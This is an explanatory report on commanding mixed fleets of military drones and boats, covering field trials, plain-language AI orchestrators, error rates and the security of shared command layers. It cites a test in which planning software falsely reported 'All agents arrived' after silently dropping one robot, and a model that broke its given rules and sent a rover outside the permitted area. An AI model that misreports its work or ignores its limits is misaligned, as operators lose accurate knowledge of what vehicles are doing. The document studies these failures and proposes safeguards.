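The number of vehicles explains surprisingly little of the overload. The highest share of overload estimates for any complete session came from an hour with 26 simulated vehicles in a hotel, where the team had gone to escape the rain. Later that afternoon, the other commander had no overload estimates with the same number of vehicles. The difference may come from the tasks or the people, or it may be noise in the estimation method, which had no speech data that day.

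The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to get a failing system to accept orders. A boat at 30 knots covers almost four kilometres in that time.

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions despite these peaks. But the study measured effort and did not test what the commanders noticed, so a calm commander who missed a stopped drone would have scored well. The *FleetScape* simulator experiment did test this.

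### Falling drones and a stale map

The 17 November shift is the most useful part of the record for judging safety. Gusts reached 28 miles an hour, the strongest the team had faced on a shift. The mobile-phone-style network linking the vehicles to the dispatcher failed repeatedly for an hour and a half, and all the vehicles had to be restarted each time the network was.

At 13:31 the commander launched the mission plan, but telemetry was not reaching the display. Almost at once, drones of one model, the 3DR Solo, began falling. Colleagues urged the commander to recall them, but the commander could not do so until telemetry returned, and the recall began only at 13:37. The team's main explanation is that the wind tilted the drones beyond their configured limit and they stopped correcting.

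The wind was a common cause of the failures, and a fault in the shared software made it impossible to respond. Adams and colleagues mention only Solos falling, so the mix of vehicles in the fleet may have limited the loss.

On another occasion, telemetry arrived at least half a minute late, and the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one commander said. A drone flying at five metres a second would have been 150 metres from its icon, in a training town only about 300 metres across.

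The same commander described a danger to people on the ground. The system handled real and simulated vehicles identically, and its automatic allocation gave tasks to both, so the commander was the only safeguard against tasking a real drone by mistake. The display marked simulated drones with a dashed box, but in one session the commander had to pick them out one by one from a launch area that also held real ones, with safety staff nearby, "knowing that a mistake there would be potentially dangerous".

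*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that the Northrop team had one operator control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Errors in positioning and sensing kept the ground robots from moving precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the opening phase of deployment and reconnaissance. The ratio of 174 vehicles to one operator therefore applies to that phase, and the later raid would have required closer coordination.

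### The people around the one operator

The Northrop team also published a list of who was there.

| Role | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | Turned the plan into orders for the fleet |
| Commander | 1 | Made the plan and changed it as the mission went on |
| Health engineer | 1 | Watched the network and the vehicles, and fixed faults remotely |
| Field operations officer | 1 | Ran launch, recovery and safety |
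| Field support | 8–9 | Placed and maintained vehicles, and watched for danger |
| Network engineer | 1 | Helped with the radio equipment |

That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person, so a force that planned for one person would be about a dozen people short. This is still far fewer people than a crew for every drone would require, and Northrop's engineers expect better hardware to reduce the need for field support.

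The Raytheon team relied on similar help. People swapped batteries, ran the dispatcher and stood in the town as safety spotters. Another team member decided which plans and tactics the commander should issue, so the "one commander" operated the controls but did not make all the decisions. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

When spotters are present, an exercise without injuries doesn't show that the fleet would be safe without them. Spotters can prevent injuries, for example by shouting a warning before a drone takes off beside a technician. An operational fleet may not have any.

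Both teams also relied heavily on planning in advance. Raytheon's engineers built mission plans beforehand and refined them in a simulator. The opening plan on the visitors' day had eight tactics, each of which sent out many vehicles. The plan divided the town into regions to reduce the risk of mid-air collisions. Northrop's operator could open a mission with nine tactics and 14 areas, routes and points drawn on the map. The map lacked some of the town's trees, so the operator drew no-go zones around them by hand.

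One Raytheon commander said that running such a plan took little effort, but that there was no real way to change it once it had started. The same commander felt "red lined" when he or she could not trust automatic allocation and had to give each vehicle its own order. This fits the simulator results on rare but harder interventions.

Both Raytheon commanders had helped develop the system and been on the project since 2017. Soldiers with a few weeks' training would probably manage fewer vehicles, though OFFSET gives no figure for them.

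### Handing an aircraft to another navy

Although OFFSET showed a lot about commanding many vehicles, it showed little about connecting systems that different countries had built separately. A British and American trial in Portugal in September 2021 dealt with that problem. *Interoperability Successfully Demonstrated Using Unmanned Systems* (Rees, 2021) describes the trial using information from the drone maker AeroVironment.

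A Puma, a small surveillance drone, took off from an American ship, and its crew passed control to C-SCAPE, a US Navy common control system on the same ship. Operators ashore used the Puma's camera to identify a moving target. A British drone boat then launched a Switchblade, a small missile that can break off its attack. The missile flew to the coordinates the Puma had supplied, and its operator confirmed the target before calling off the strike. In a later demonstration, the British control system MAPLE took full control of an airborne Puma and its camera.

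The connection used STANAG 4586 at level 4, which covers flying the aircraft but not launching or landing it. A separate recovery system helped the Puma return to the moving ship.

The trial is good evidence that two navies' software can fly the same aircraft, but it provides little evidence of how reliably it can do so. Rees mentions regular handovers between the ship, the boat, the beach and the headquarters, but doesn't report how many were attempted, how many failed or how long they took. A buyer would want to know how long an aircraft spent with no station in control, and whether two crews ever both thought they had control.

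A single boat has since provided a longer test of handovers. In 2025 the US Navy sent the Lightfish, a solar-powered drone boat, across the Atlantic to Portugal in just over two months, and it arrived with only minor damage. *Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) reports that the Navy's fleets passed control of the boat between them at least twice a day, which comes to roughly 140 handovers or more. The test involved one slow vessel within one navy, and the account is the Navy's own, but weeks of repeated handovers are harder to stage than an afternoon's demonstration.

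Hagen also quotes US Navy officer Alexander Varon, who said people underestimate "just how manned unmanned operations are". Varon was referring to the crews who launch, recover and maintain the craft, and to engineers in South Carolina who connect different types of craft into one system.

### Nine control systems around one frigate

The 2021 trial was part of REPMUS, an exercise that the Portuguese Navy and NATO hold every year. The 2026 exercise involved more than 3,700 participants, 300 unmanned systems, 60 companies and representatives of 36 navies (NATO, 2026). That is about 12 participants per unmanned system, although many participants attended to observe, sell or do research.

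In one event a Portuguese frigate patrolled with up to 30 drone boats and aircraft as escorts, while more than 60 others attacked it. Nine separate control systems took part. *REPMUS 26* (Willett, 2026) reports that they could work together because each complied with STANAG 4817, a standard for air, land and sea, which was unfinished a few years earlier. A Portuguese officer said that all nine received the same feed and displayed the same picture.

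That is progress on the swivel-chair problem, but one wrong position can appear on nine screens at once, each seeming to confirm the others. Sharing control is also harder than sharing a picture, and Willett does not say whether any of the nine systems could command another's vehicles, or how many operators there were. The organisers did not discuss the outcome of the attack at the time.

Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025) describes a related step in the Baltic, where a NATO task force sent data from drone boats into the alliance's maritime analysis software. The reported success was again in sending information towards headquarters, where an error misleads people but doesn't directly steer a boat.

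REPMUS lets navies try equipment at sea with partners they would fight alongside, and Ukrainian participants bring combat experience. It is much weaker as evidence of safety, because organisers choose the area and the script, and companies attend partly to win customers. The makers report no failures in the REPMUS trials, which is hard to believe of new software at sea. Raytheon's fallen drones are on record because researchers reported the bad shifts as well as the good ones.

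According to Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO’s uncrewed systems development challenge?*, NATO still had no way by June 2026 to turn more than a decade of such experiments into capability across the alliance.

### Central tasking and vehicles that divide the work

Most of these systems assign tasks centrally. If one of the two boats on the coast detects an object near the rocks, a central orchestrator compares both boats' positions and batteries and sends the better placed one to investigate. The orchestrator needs recent data from both boats and a working link to the one it chooses. *An Experimental Approach to the Challenges of Mission Planning* (Turnock, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 British project that aimed to control a mixed fleet through a single mission management system.

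Alternatively, the boats can assign the task themselves. The boat that detects the object broadcasts the task, each boat calculates how soon it could get there, and the one that would arrive first takes the job and notifies the other. This works without any contact with the shore, provided the boats can communicate with each other. If they cannot, both may head for the same rocks with no warning that the other is coming.

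Boats from different makers would need a common language for such bargaining. A NATO research group, SCI-343, has worked on one. SeeByte, a British software company contracted to support the group, gives its title as "Enabling Federated, Collaborative Autonomy". The group aims for a protocol that lets vehicles with any autonomy software cooperate when communications are limited. Ball (2021), in *Interoperability for Multi-Domain Robotic Vehicles*, reports that SeeByte planned to demonstrate the protocol at REPMUS in 2022, using its own program, Neptune. Vehicles running Neptune take on tasks automatically, swap them, and take over the tasks of one that breaks down.

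SeeByte's *Vehicle Interoperability* describes two later trials. In 2023, three underwater vehicles from the American, British and Dutch navies searched for objects together and went back to identify what they had found. The 2024 trial used four vehicles, and operators also used SeeByte's control software to send a remotely operated underwater vehicle to a contact that an American vehicle had found.

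Underwater vehicles are a demanding case because radio barely penetrates seawater, but all the vehicles that shared tasks in the trials ran Neptune. The trials therefore show that navies can cooperate when they use the same program. They leave open whether two companies' programs could negotiate with each other, which was the goal of SCI-343.

OFFSET offers better evidence about what poor communications do to a fleet. Northrop's team began with fixed Wi-Fi access points, but the concrete buildings created dead zones, so it switched to a mesh network, in which vehicles relay each other's messages. The standard messaging in ROS 2 then could not handle more than a few tens of vehicles, so the engineers wrote a replacement. Raytheon's team kept a central base station. According to Northrop's engineers, two neighbouring drones in that design could exchange messages only if both could reach the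 base station, which increased the risk of collision.

How messages travel and who assigns tasks are separate choices, and a fleet's designers can get one right and the other wrong. Vehicles on a mesh network don't necessarily divide up tasks among themselves. Northrop's vehicles had software for bidding on tasks, but one operator still gave the orders.

In *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*, McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that much research on drone networks assumes idealised conditions and needs trials with real radios. Their own trials used only drones and also ran into limits on power and sensing.

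Vehicles that negotiate with each other can probably continue a mission longer when the link to the operator fails, but the operator cannot stop them until the link returns. The operator also cannot stop centrally controlled vehicles during an outage if they continue their last task, as Raytheon's did when they lost contact inside buildings.

A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. The organisers would give the same fleet the same search twice, once with central tasking and once with negotiation, and cut the network halfway through each run without warning the operator. They would count the tasks that two vehicles attempted and the tasks that no vehicle finished, and time how long each vehicle took to respond to a stop order.

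## Tests of AI that turns plain-language orders into vehicle commands

OFFSET's commanders gave orders by choosing tactics that engineers had already programmed. The Pentagon now wants an operator to say in ordinary English what a fleet should do and have software work out the commands. Such software usually contains a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary sentences. This spares the operator from learning menus, but it adds the risk that the software can misinterpret an order.

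### A $100 million contest

DIU launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026, together with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's organisation for autonomous weapons. They offered up to $100 million in prizes and gave companies until 25 January to apply. Entrants' software has to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make.

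Companies could enter the contest only before the first "sprint", a short round of development and testing, and any company that fails a sprint is eliminated. Entrants had to be ready to start testing within 10 days of selection, with harder stages to follow over six months, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes five phases that begin with software alone and move on to real vehicles. The later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the Pentagon has armed fleets in mind.

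DIU's guidance to companies includes two sample orders. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal line with each craft behind and to the left of the one ahead. The other tells the craft to "hold position, conserve battery" and do nothing more until they get new orders, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". According to NextGen Defense, entrants supply only software, which must work with existing military vehicles after minimal modification. The orchestrator will therefore still need adapters to communicate with each vehicle.

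On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon said that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America. No results had appeared by early December. A six-month schedule would have ended in about August, so the contest is either running late or has been expanded. Outsiders cannot yet tell how many companies remain or how many orders their software got wrong.

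### Knowing which vehicles can still hear

DIU expects jamming and obstacles to cut the link between the operator and the fleet, so its guidance calls for "realistic representations of communications availability and autonomous behavior, preventing false assumptions of control".

Suppose a drone boat on the coast passes behind a headland and loses its link. The operator says "everyone stop", and the software replies "all vehicles stopping". Four vehicles stop, but the boat continues along its route while the operator turns to something else. A display that met DIU's requirement would show that the boat last reported 40 seconds ago, that it has not received the order, and what it will do by itself in the meantime.

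A reply in plain language makes this mistake easier because one unqualified sentence can describe the whole fleet. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) recorded an example with simulated robots. Their route-planning software reported "All agents arrived" while one of the robots in the original order was still at its starting point. The software had replanned without that robot and then checked only the others. The final record marked the mission as unsuccessful, but an operator who acted on the first message would have been wrong about where the robot was. Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately.

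DIU could test its requirement by cutting the link to one vehicle without warning, then asking the operator which vehicles would stop if ordered to.

### One order, from microphone to motor

A rescue helicopter is due over the beach. The operator wants all five vehicles to stay where they are unless a swimmer drifts past a line of buoys, in which case a boat should go to the swimmer. The operator says "hold position unless something crosses the line".

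| Step | What the software does | How the order can change |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns sound into text | The operator pauses after "position", and the software treats the pause as the end of the order |
| Interpretation | Works out what the words refer to | "The line" becomes the edge of the search area instead of the buoys |
| Division into tasks | Splits the order into jobs | Every vehicle gets "hold", and nobody gets the job of watching the buoys |
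| Assignment | Chooses a vehicle for each job | Both boats get the job of going to the same swimmer |
| Checks | Compares the plan with rules and limits | The plan passes because every vehicle is able to hold |
| Confirmation | Shows the plan to the operator | The screen repeats the operator's own words, which hides the wrong line |
| Execution | Sends each vehicle its native commands | A boat takes "hold" to mean "motors off" and drifts |

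A pause in the middle of a spoken order could realistically cause an error. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype whose speech recogniser delivers its final text when it detects silence. If an operator said "hold position" and then stopped to look at the buoys, a system like this would receive an unconditional order, followed by a fragment. The prototype avoids many other errors by accepting only a fixed list of phrases, such as "go left", and discarding the rest. But no list can cover every condition an operator might attach to an order, so developers turn to language models.

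The worst misreading on the coast would be to take the operator's word "something" literally. The helicopter would then count, so if it crossed the line, the condition would be met and the vehicles would be free to move just when they most needed to stay still.

DIU's sample order is clearer because it names the line and limits the condition to threats, but it omits what the craft should do once a threat has crossed. "Conserve battery" can also conflict with "hold position", since a quadcopter saves power by landing and a boat by switching off its motors and drifting. A human crew would probably know from the briefing which instruction mattered more.

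The condition can also be lost because the software has no way to express it. In Tuzov and colleagues' system, a plan can tell robots to move, form up, break formation or do nothing, in sequence or in parallel, but it has no way to say "unless". A model would have to leave out the condition or return "do nothing" with a human-readable reason. If it left out the condition, the plan would still be valid even though part of the order was missing. STANAG 4586 has messages for activities with conditions, but support for them is optional, so a condition might reach one aircraft and not another.

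In the same project, five of 13 simulated missions that used a language model had duplicate assignments, in which the model sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already handling. A fixed rule removed the duplicate in two of these missions, and the other three succeeded anyway. On the coast, a duplicate could send both boats to one swimmer and leave the rest of the water unwatched.

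Confirmation is the operator's last chance to catch such errors. In a demonstration of Anduril's software, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*, an engineer set four simulated drones moving with the words "Mustang, fence in". Before sending them to intercept an approaching aircraft, the software said "Authorization requested for approval", and the engineer replied "Authorized, commit all". The spoken request did not name the action, so the engineer had to know it from the screen or the plan. On the coast, a good confirmation would highlight the buoys on the map, name the boat that will respond, and state that aircraft do not count.

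### How often models get fleet orders wrong

Published error rates come mostly from simulators and written tests, and they measure different things. Tuzov and colleagues tested whether models could write a usable plan for a fleet. They gave each model 44 commands, five times each, and checked each plan's structure and whether it met a few of the command's requirements, such as including the robots the command named.

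*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) examined which commands reached the robots. In a simulator, a model planned missions in which a drone searches for a victim and a rover drives to the position the drone reports. Eight of the 20 scenarios contained a deliberate fault, such as an unavailable robot or a destination outside the permitted area. The team also ran 20 scenarios in which a humanoid robot loads objects onto a four-legged one, with software standing in for the robots.

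*Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) tests a system called LAN2CB on nine multi-robot missions. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) covers robots in general rather than fleets, and compares the number of workable plans with the number that are also safe.

| Source | Model or system | Sample | Errors |
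|---|---|---|---|
| Tuzov and colleagues | Five small models on a local computer | 220 plans per model | 12.7–30.0% of plans failed the checks |
| Tuzov and colleagues | Four models on remote servers | 220 plans per model | 6.8–10.5% of plans failed the checks |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-5.4-mini, with the rules in its instructions | 20 drone-and-rover scenarios | 23% of steps were invalid but reached the robots |
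| Liu and colleagues | The same | 20 scenarios with stand-in robots | 26% of steps were invalid but went through |
| *Compositional Coordination* | LAN2CB, with orders in an expert's template | Nine missions in three categories | 0%, 7% and 13% of attempts failed, by category |
| *Using large language models for embodied planning* | Those of 23 models that completed over 90% of tasks | 1,044 hard tasks from a benchmark of 12,279 | 19–52% of completed plans were unsafe |

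Many of the failures in the first two rows would be a nuisance rather than a danger, because a vehicle cannot act on a plan that the software cannot read. The plans that passed are more worrying, because one test case counted the robots' destinations without checking them against the places in the order. A plan could pass that test and still send every robot to the wrong beach.

*Tuzov and colleagues* also report 18 simulated missions in which the robots completed every task. This is not a success rate, because two of these runs replaced earlier ones that had stalled, after the team changed its software.

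The 23 per cent in Liu and colleagues' simulation would be too high an estimate for routine use, since they deliberately put faults into eight of the 20 scenarios. The more important finding is that the model broke rules it had been given. All eight faulty steps got through, and six of them moved a robot. In one case the rover kept driving towards a destination outside the permitted area until the five-minute time limit.

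The general robot tests point to a related weakness. The models had to identify dangers themselves, as a model directing vehicles on the coast would have to realise that the tide covers the track behind the dunes. Larger open-source models were much better than smaller ones at producing plans that worked, but hardly any better at noticing danger.

Most of these tests used small or older models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. The results for small models are still relevant because DIU warns that the orchestrator may eventually have to run without the cloud. A military unit might then depend on a model small enough for a computer in a vehicle. The local models that Tuzov and colleagues tested ran on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

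A change of settings can affect the pass rate as much as a change of model. When the team required one local model to answer in a fixed format, its pass rate fell from 87.3 to 19.1 per cent. The same requirement raised a smaller model's rate from 70.0 to 77.7 per cent. A buyer would therefore need to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

Demonstrations can easily make such software look more reliable than it is. Without the fixed format, that smaller model produced at least one passing plan in five attempts for 93.2 per cent of the commands, but only 70.0 per cent of its individual plans passed. A company that could repeat each order until it worked would therefore show a far higher success rate than an operator would get with one attempt.

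*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that identical inputs can lead to different swarm behaviour. In one session that Tuzov and colleagues recorded, an operator asked twice for a column. The first plan put the robots one behind another, and the second put them side by side. The software accepted the second plan and the robots formed up, but the route planner then could find no path for a group that wide. In open water, where a wide group has room to move, boats would have set off in the wrong formation.

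### Treating an order as a request

The most promising designs let the language model propose actions and give ordinary, fixed code the power to refuse them. In Liu and colleagues' system, this code checks every step just before it goes to a robot:

- The robot must have the skill that the step calls for.
- The details must be valid, and a place or object that the user named must not have changed.
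- The step must be the next one that the mission's rules allow.
- The robot must be available and in the right state.
- Any information that the mission was meant to produce along the way must exist.

The last check matters because nobody knows the victim's position when the model writes the plan. In one kind of test, the drone found the victim but sent a corrupted position. The checks kept the rover where it was. Without them, the model guessed a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there.

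The fixed checks stopped every invalid step from reaching the robots in both sets of scenarios. To confirm that the checks were responsible, the team ran identical plans for the humanoid pair with and without them. Nine invalid steps out of 35 got through without the checks, and none did with them.

These results are good evidence that rules belong in code as well as in the model's instructions. They are weaker evidence that the checks would catch the faults that occur on a real coast, because the same team chose the test faults and wrote the rules. The drone-and-rover tests recorded no errors, but the sample was so small that the true error rate could be as high as 8 per cent. The checks added only 0.8 seconds to average planning time, raising it from 2.2 to 3.0 seconds. A boat at 30 knots covers about 46 metres in three seconds.

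More information can make a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one test, the order was to carry a red cube to a "rooftop helipad" that did not exist. The model with the least information produced a skill that no robot had, which any simple check would reject. The model with the full list of skills and places substituted a real destination called "dropoff". Liu and colleagues' checks caught this because the user had named the helipad. They would be much less useful for "the line", which could correctly refer to the buoys, the geofence or the edge of the search area. Software that finds more than one possible line should prompt the operator to choose between them.

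In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) filter the spoken or typed command for safety before the model writes a plan, then compare the plan with a list of actions the swarm can perform. They tested eleven open models and concluded that both checks remain necessary.

Nelson and colleagues treat every order as a request, even one as simple as "go forward". Their system first estimates how likely it is to have interpreted the order correctly. It then predicts the drone's path and compares it with the terrain, nearby drones and the limits of safe flight. The drone can move only if its data on nearby drones is recent enough. A single request can move it at most one metre sideways or half a metre up or down, and it must stay within a set distance of where it started, for example five metres. If something goes wrong on the way, the drone stops and hovers.

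The same approach could make the coastal "hold unless" order safer. Before accepting it, the software would check that the boat can hold its position in the present current, that the line exists on the map, and that some vehicle can see it. While the order is in force, the boat would have to stay a set distance from the rocks and keep enough charge to get home. After some time, such as ten minutes, the software would prompt the operator to confirm that the order still stands.

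If a requested movement is unsafe, Nelson and colleagues' system can shorten it until it is safe. This is sensible for a drone told to fly towards a hillside, but it can defeat the purpose of other orders. A quadcopter told to move out of a helicopter's path may still be in it if it goes only halfway, so the operator needs to see that the software has changed the order. The system's fallback is to stop and hover, so boats would need a different one. So far, the system has been tested only in a laboratory with one simulated drone, without wind, radio delay or satellite-navigation errors.

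Borghoff and colleagues add an expiry time to the evidence behind a decision. In their design, the vehicles receive a mission only when sensor reports that are recent and close together in time coincide with an authorisation. For the line of buoys, the system could not combine an old radar contact with a new camera image and send a boat after a swimmer who had already left the water.

### The case for plain language, and its price

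Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to command machines "the way they already command", without clicking through menus or programming behaviours. Breaking Defense adds that most people talk faster than they type, and that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. It also warns that voice interfaces still lag behind text.

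Plain-language orders could save operators a lot of work, since one sentence could replace five separate orders. Someone who has never seen the boat's menus could still stop it. But the tests by Tuzov and Liu and their colleagues measured software rather than operators, so they do not show how much training or effort plain language saves. Time spent checking the software's interpretation would reduce that saving.

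A language model can misread an order and describe the wrong command in clear, confident English. A busy operator is likely to approve it, which is a form of automation bias. Menus mostly avoid this problem because they show which item is selected, so the operator can see a wrong choice.

A single misreading can also affect every vehicle at once. Suppose one order in a hundred is misread. If the operator gives five vehicles separate orders and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are misdirected is one in ten billion. If one spoken order controls all five, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of misdirected vehicles is the same in both cases, but misreading the single order leaves no correctly directed vehicle to help.

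One sensible compromise would be to let the operator speak freely but show the resulting order as a short, fixed form listing the vehicles, the action, the location, the end time, and what happens if the link fails. Anything the operator left out would appear as a blank to fill in or a clearly marked assumption. Routine orders might need only a glance, while orders that move the whole fleet would need explicit approval. A *stop* order should work at once, without passing through the language model.

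### If the model only translates

OpenAI is a partner of two defence companies that the Pentagon selected for its contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). They said it would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting. Several defence officials want a similar limit on generative AI as a whole, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

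Other companies planned to divide the work differently. In its unsuccessful bid, Anthropic proposed that its model, Claude, would both translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, with people able to monitor and stop it, according to NDTV. SpaceX and xAI, whose joint bid succeeded, are reportedly working on the whole project. Google's bid also succeeded, but the company left the contest on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Much of this information comes from unnamed people and describes plans, so the finished systems may differ.

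A model that only translates orders cannot start an action by itself, and its output can be a short, structured order that fixed code can check and a person can read. Engineers can also replace the model without changing the software that controls weapons.

A model that only translates orders can still change what the fleet does. In "hold position unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", something has to decide what counts as a threat. If the model translates "a threat" as "any vessel", the software or person responsible for targeting receives a much wider instruction than the commander gave. The model in Liu and colleagues' tests also only wrote plans, but without the fixed checks, other software carried out the bad ones.

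The limit's effect depends on how much the order leaves open. "Quadcopter two, hold at 50 metres" leaves the model little to decide, but "Search this coast before dark" requires it to choose the routes, heights and vehicles unless other software does so. A model that fills in these details is planning, even if the contract calls its job something else. For armed vehicles, the kind of target, the area and the time limit should come from a person or from a list that a person has approved, and rules on human judgment may require more.

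Testers could measure how well a translator preserves meaning by giving it pairs of orders that differ in one important word, such as "hold position until the helicopter crosses the line" and "hold position after the helicopter crosses the line". They would compare what each vehicle does, because two correct translations can still become the same command in an adapter that has no field for the condition.

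## What security studies say about a shared command layer

A vehicle can receive a correctly translated order from someone who has no right to give it. With three consoles on the coast, a person who steals the password for the boats' console can command two boats. If one layer commands all five vehicles, one stolen password may be enough to take control of the whole fleet.

### How far one failure can reach

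In one example from early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller, so he extracted the digital token that proved to DJI that he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras and switch on their microphones, but he reported the fault instead of exploiting it. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to the central server that relayed the messages. The server checked that a user was genuine but did not limit which machines that user could reach.

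The US Army found similar gaps in an early version of NGC2, a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. An internal memo warned that the Army could not control "who sees what", monitor what users were doing or verify that the software was secure, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the concerns had already been resolved in normal development. Palantir, another supplier, said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. Security teams now scan new software continuously, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences during trials, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). This work matters more now that the Army has made both companies' software part of NGC2's common data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*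 (2026).

Software updates can spread a problem just as widely. *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the German military grounded drones made by Quantum Systems in November 2026 after a cyberattack on the company. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that hackers had planted malware in updates to the company's Qbase software, though the company says there was "no risk". The owner of a mixed fleet can ground one maker's aircraft and keep using the rest, but an owner who doubted an update to the shared layer would have to ground every vehicle that has no other controller.

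An attack can halt work without altering any vehicle software. In July 2025 hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", Russian firmware that adapts DJI drones for combat. The developers found no changes to the firmware but told hundreds of service centres to stop using their terminals. Shakirov estimates in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the pause could delay 500 to 560 drones a day.

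Fleets can also share a communications supplier, whose faults and decisions can both affect them. In August 2025, an outage of the Starlink satellite network halted a US Navy test with two dozen drone boats for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). Elon Musk's limits on the service have sent armed forces looking for alternatives, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026).

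### Three consoles or one layer

Suppose each of the three consoles on the coast has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 5.9 per cent, and the chance of losing all three consoles is eight in a million. A shared layer with the same 2 per cent risk would have fewer break-ins, but each one could affect every vehicle, so the owner would be 2,500 times as likely to lose the whole fleet.

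In practice, break-ins at separate consoles are rarely independent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) points out that attackers can target the people at a control station, for example with deceptive emails, as well as its equipment. Separate consoles offer little protection if one operator keeps the passwords for all of them on the same tablet. A shared layer is easier to monitor and repair, because one team can check one set of records and install one fix, but it doesn't remove any weaknesses in the manufacturers' software and radios.

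A compromised vehicle can also endanger the control station and the rest of the fleet. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) describes a talk about compromised drones that exploit the trust of neighbouring drones or their control station. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that use large AI models, cites an experiment in which one compromised robot led its team into coordinated unsafe actions. The layer should therefore check telemetry as carefully as it checks orders.

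### What signing and encryption add

MAVLink, the message format that many adapters use to reach small drones, does not authenticate or encrypt messages by default. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* calls this intentional for development and testing, and makes whoever assembles the system responsible for securing it. MAVLink's designers wanted a light, fast format, and typical telemetry radios carry only 19.2 to 250 kilobits a second, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). On an open link, a vehicle cannot distinguish the operator's station from a stranger's. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software weaknesses, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for this default.

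Three kinds of protection help in different ways:

- Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection.
- Encryption hides the content, so an eavesdropper cannot learn where the boats are going.
- Message signing adds a short code, computed from the message and a secret key, that lets the vehicle detect a forged or altered order. Anyone listening can still read the order.

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional signature that adds 13 bytes to each message. Its code is 48 bits long, so a random guess has about one chance in 281 trillion of being right. A timestamp lets the vehicle reject a copy of an earlier order. But the vehicle can still accept an order that arrives 30 seconds late if nothing newer has come from the same sender. A boat near rocks therefore also needs a shorter time limit on its orders.

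The signature proves that the sender has the key, but many machines may have it. PX4 requires the same key on every ground station and onboard computer that communicates with the vehicle. If the owner uses one key for the whole fleet, a lost quadcopter contains the key for every other vehicle. PX4 also accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, including the "heartbeat" that shows a sender is still present. Many operators don't use signing, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which attributes this partly to hardware and performance limits.

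Even perfect authentication does not stop the wrong person from sending commands through a genuine station. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) discusses SMACCMPilot, a research autopilot that accepted only authenticated, correctly formed commands. A command could pass both tests and still harm the aircraft, so a vehicle also needs to check what a command would make it do.

### How NC2S protects commercial vehicles

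*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes the New Command and Control System (NC2S), built for a Portuguese Army project. NC2S adds such protections to commercial software without changing it. A small program called a proxy runs beside the control station's software, and another runs beside the vehicle's autopilot. The station's proxy wraps each MAVLink message in a protected one, and the vehicle's proxy checks the protected message, unwraps it and passes the original to the autopilot.

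NC2S separates a machine's identity from its authority. An offline certificate authority gives each machine a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity. The mission commander then signs a credential that allows one station to send one vehicle certain kinds of message until a set time. The permissions are based on NATO's levels of control, so a station might be allowed to monitor a boat but not to move it. The receiving proxy checks every message against these permissions.

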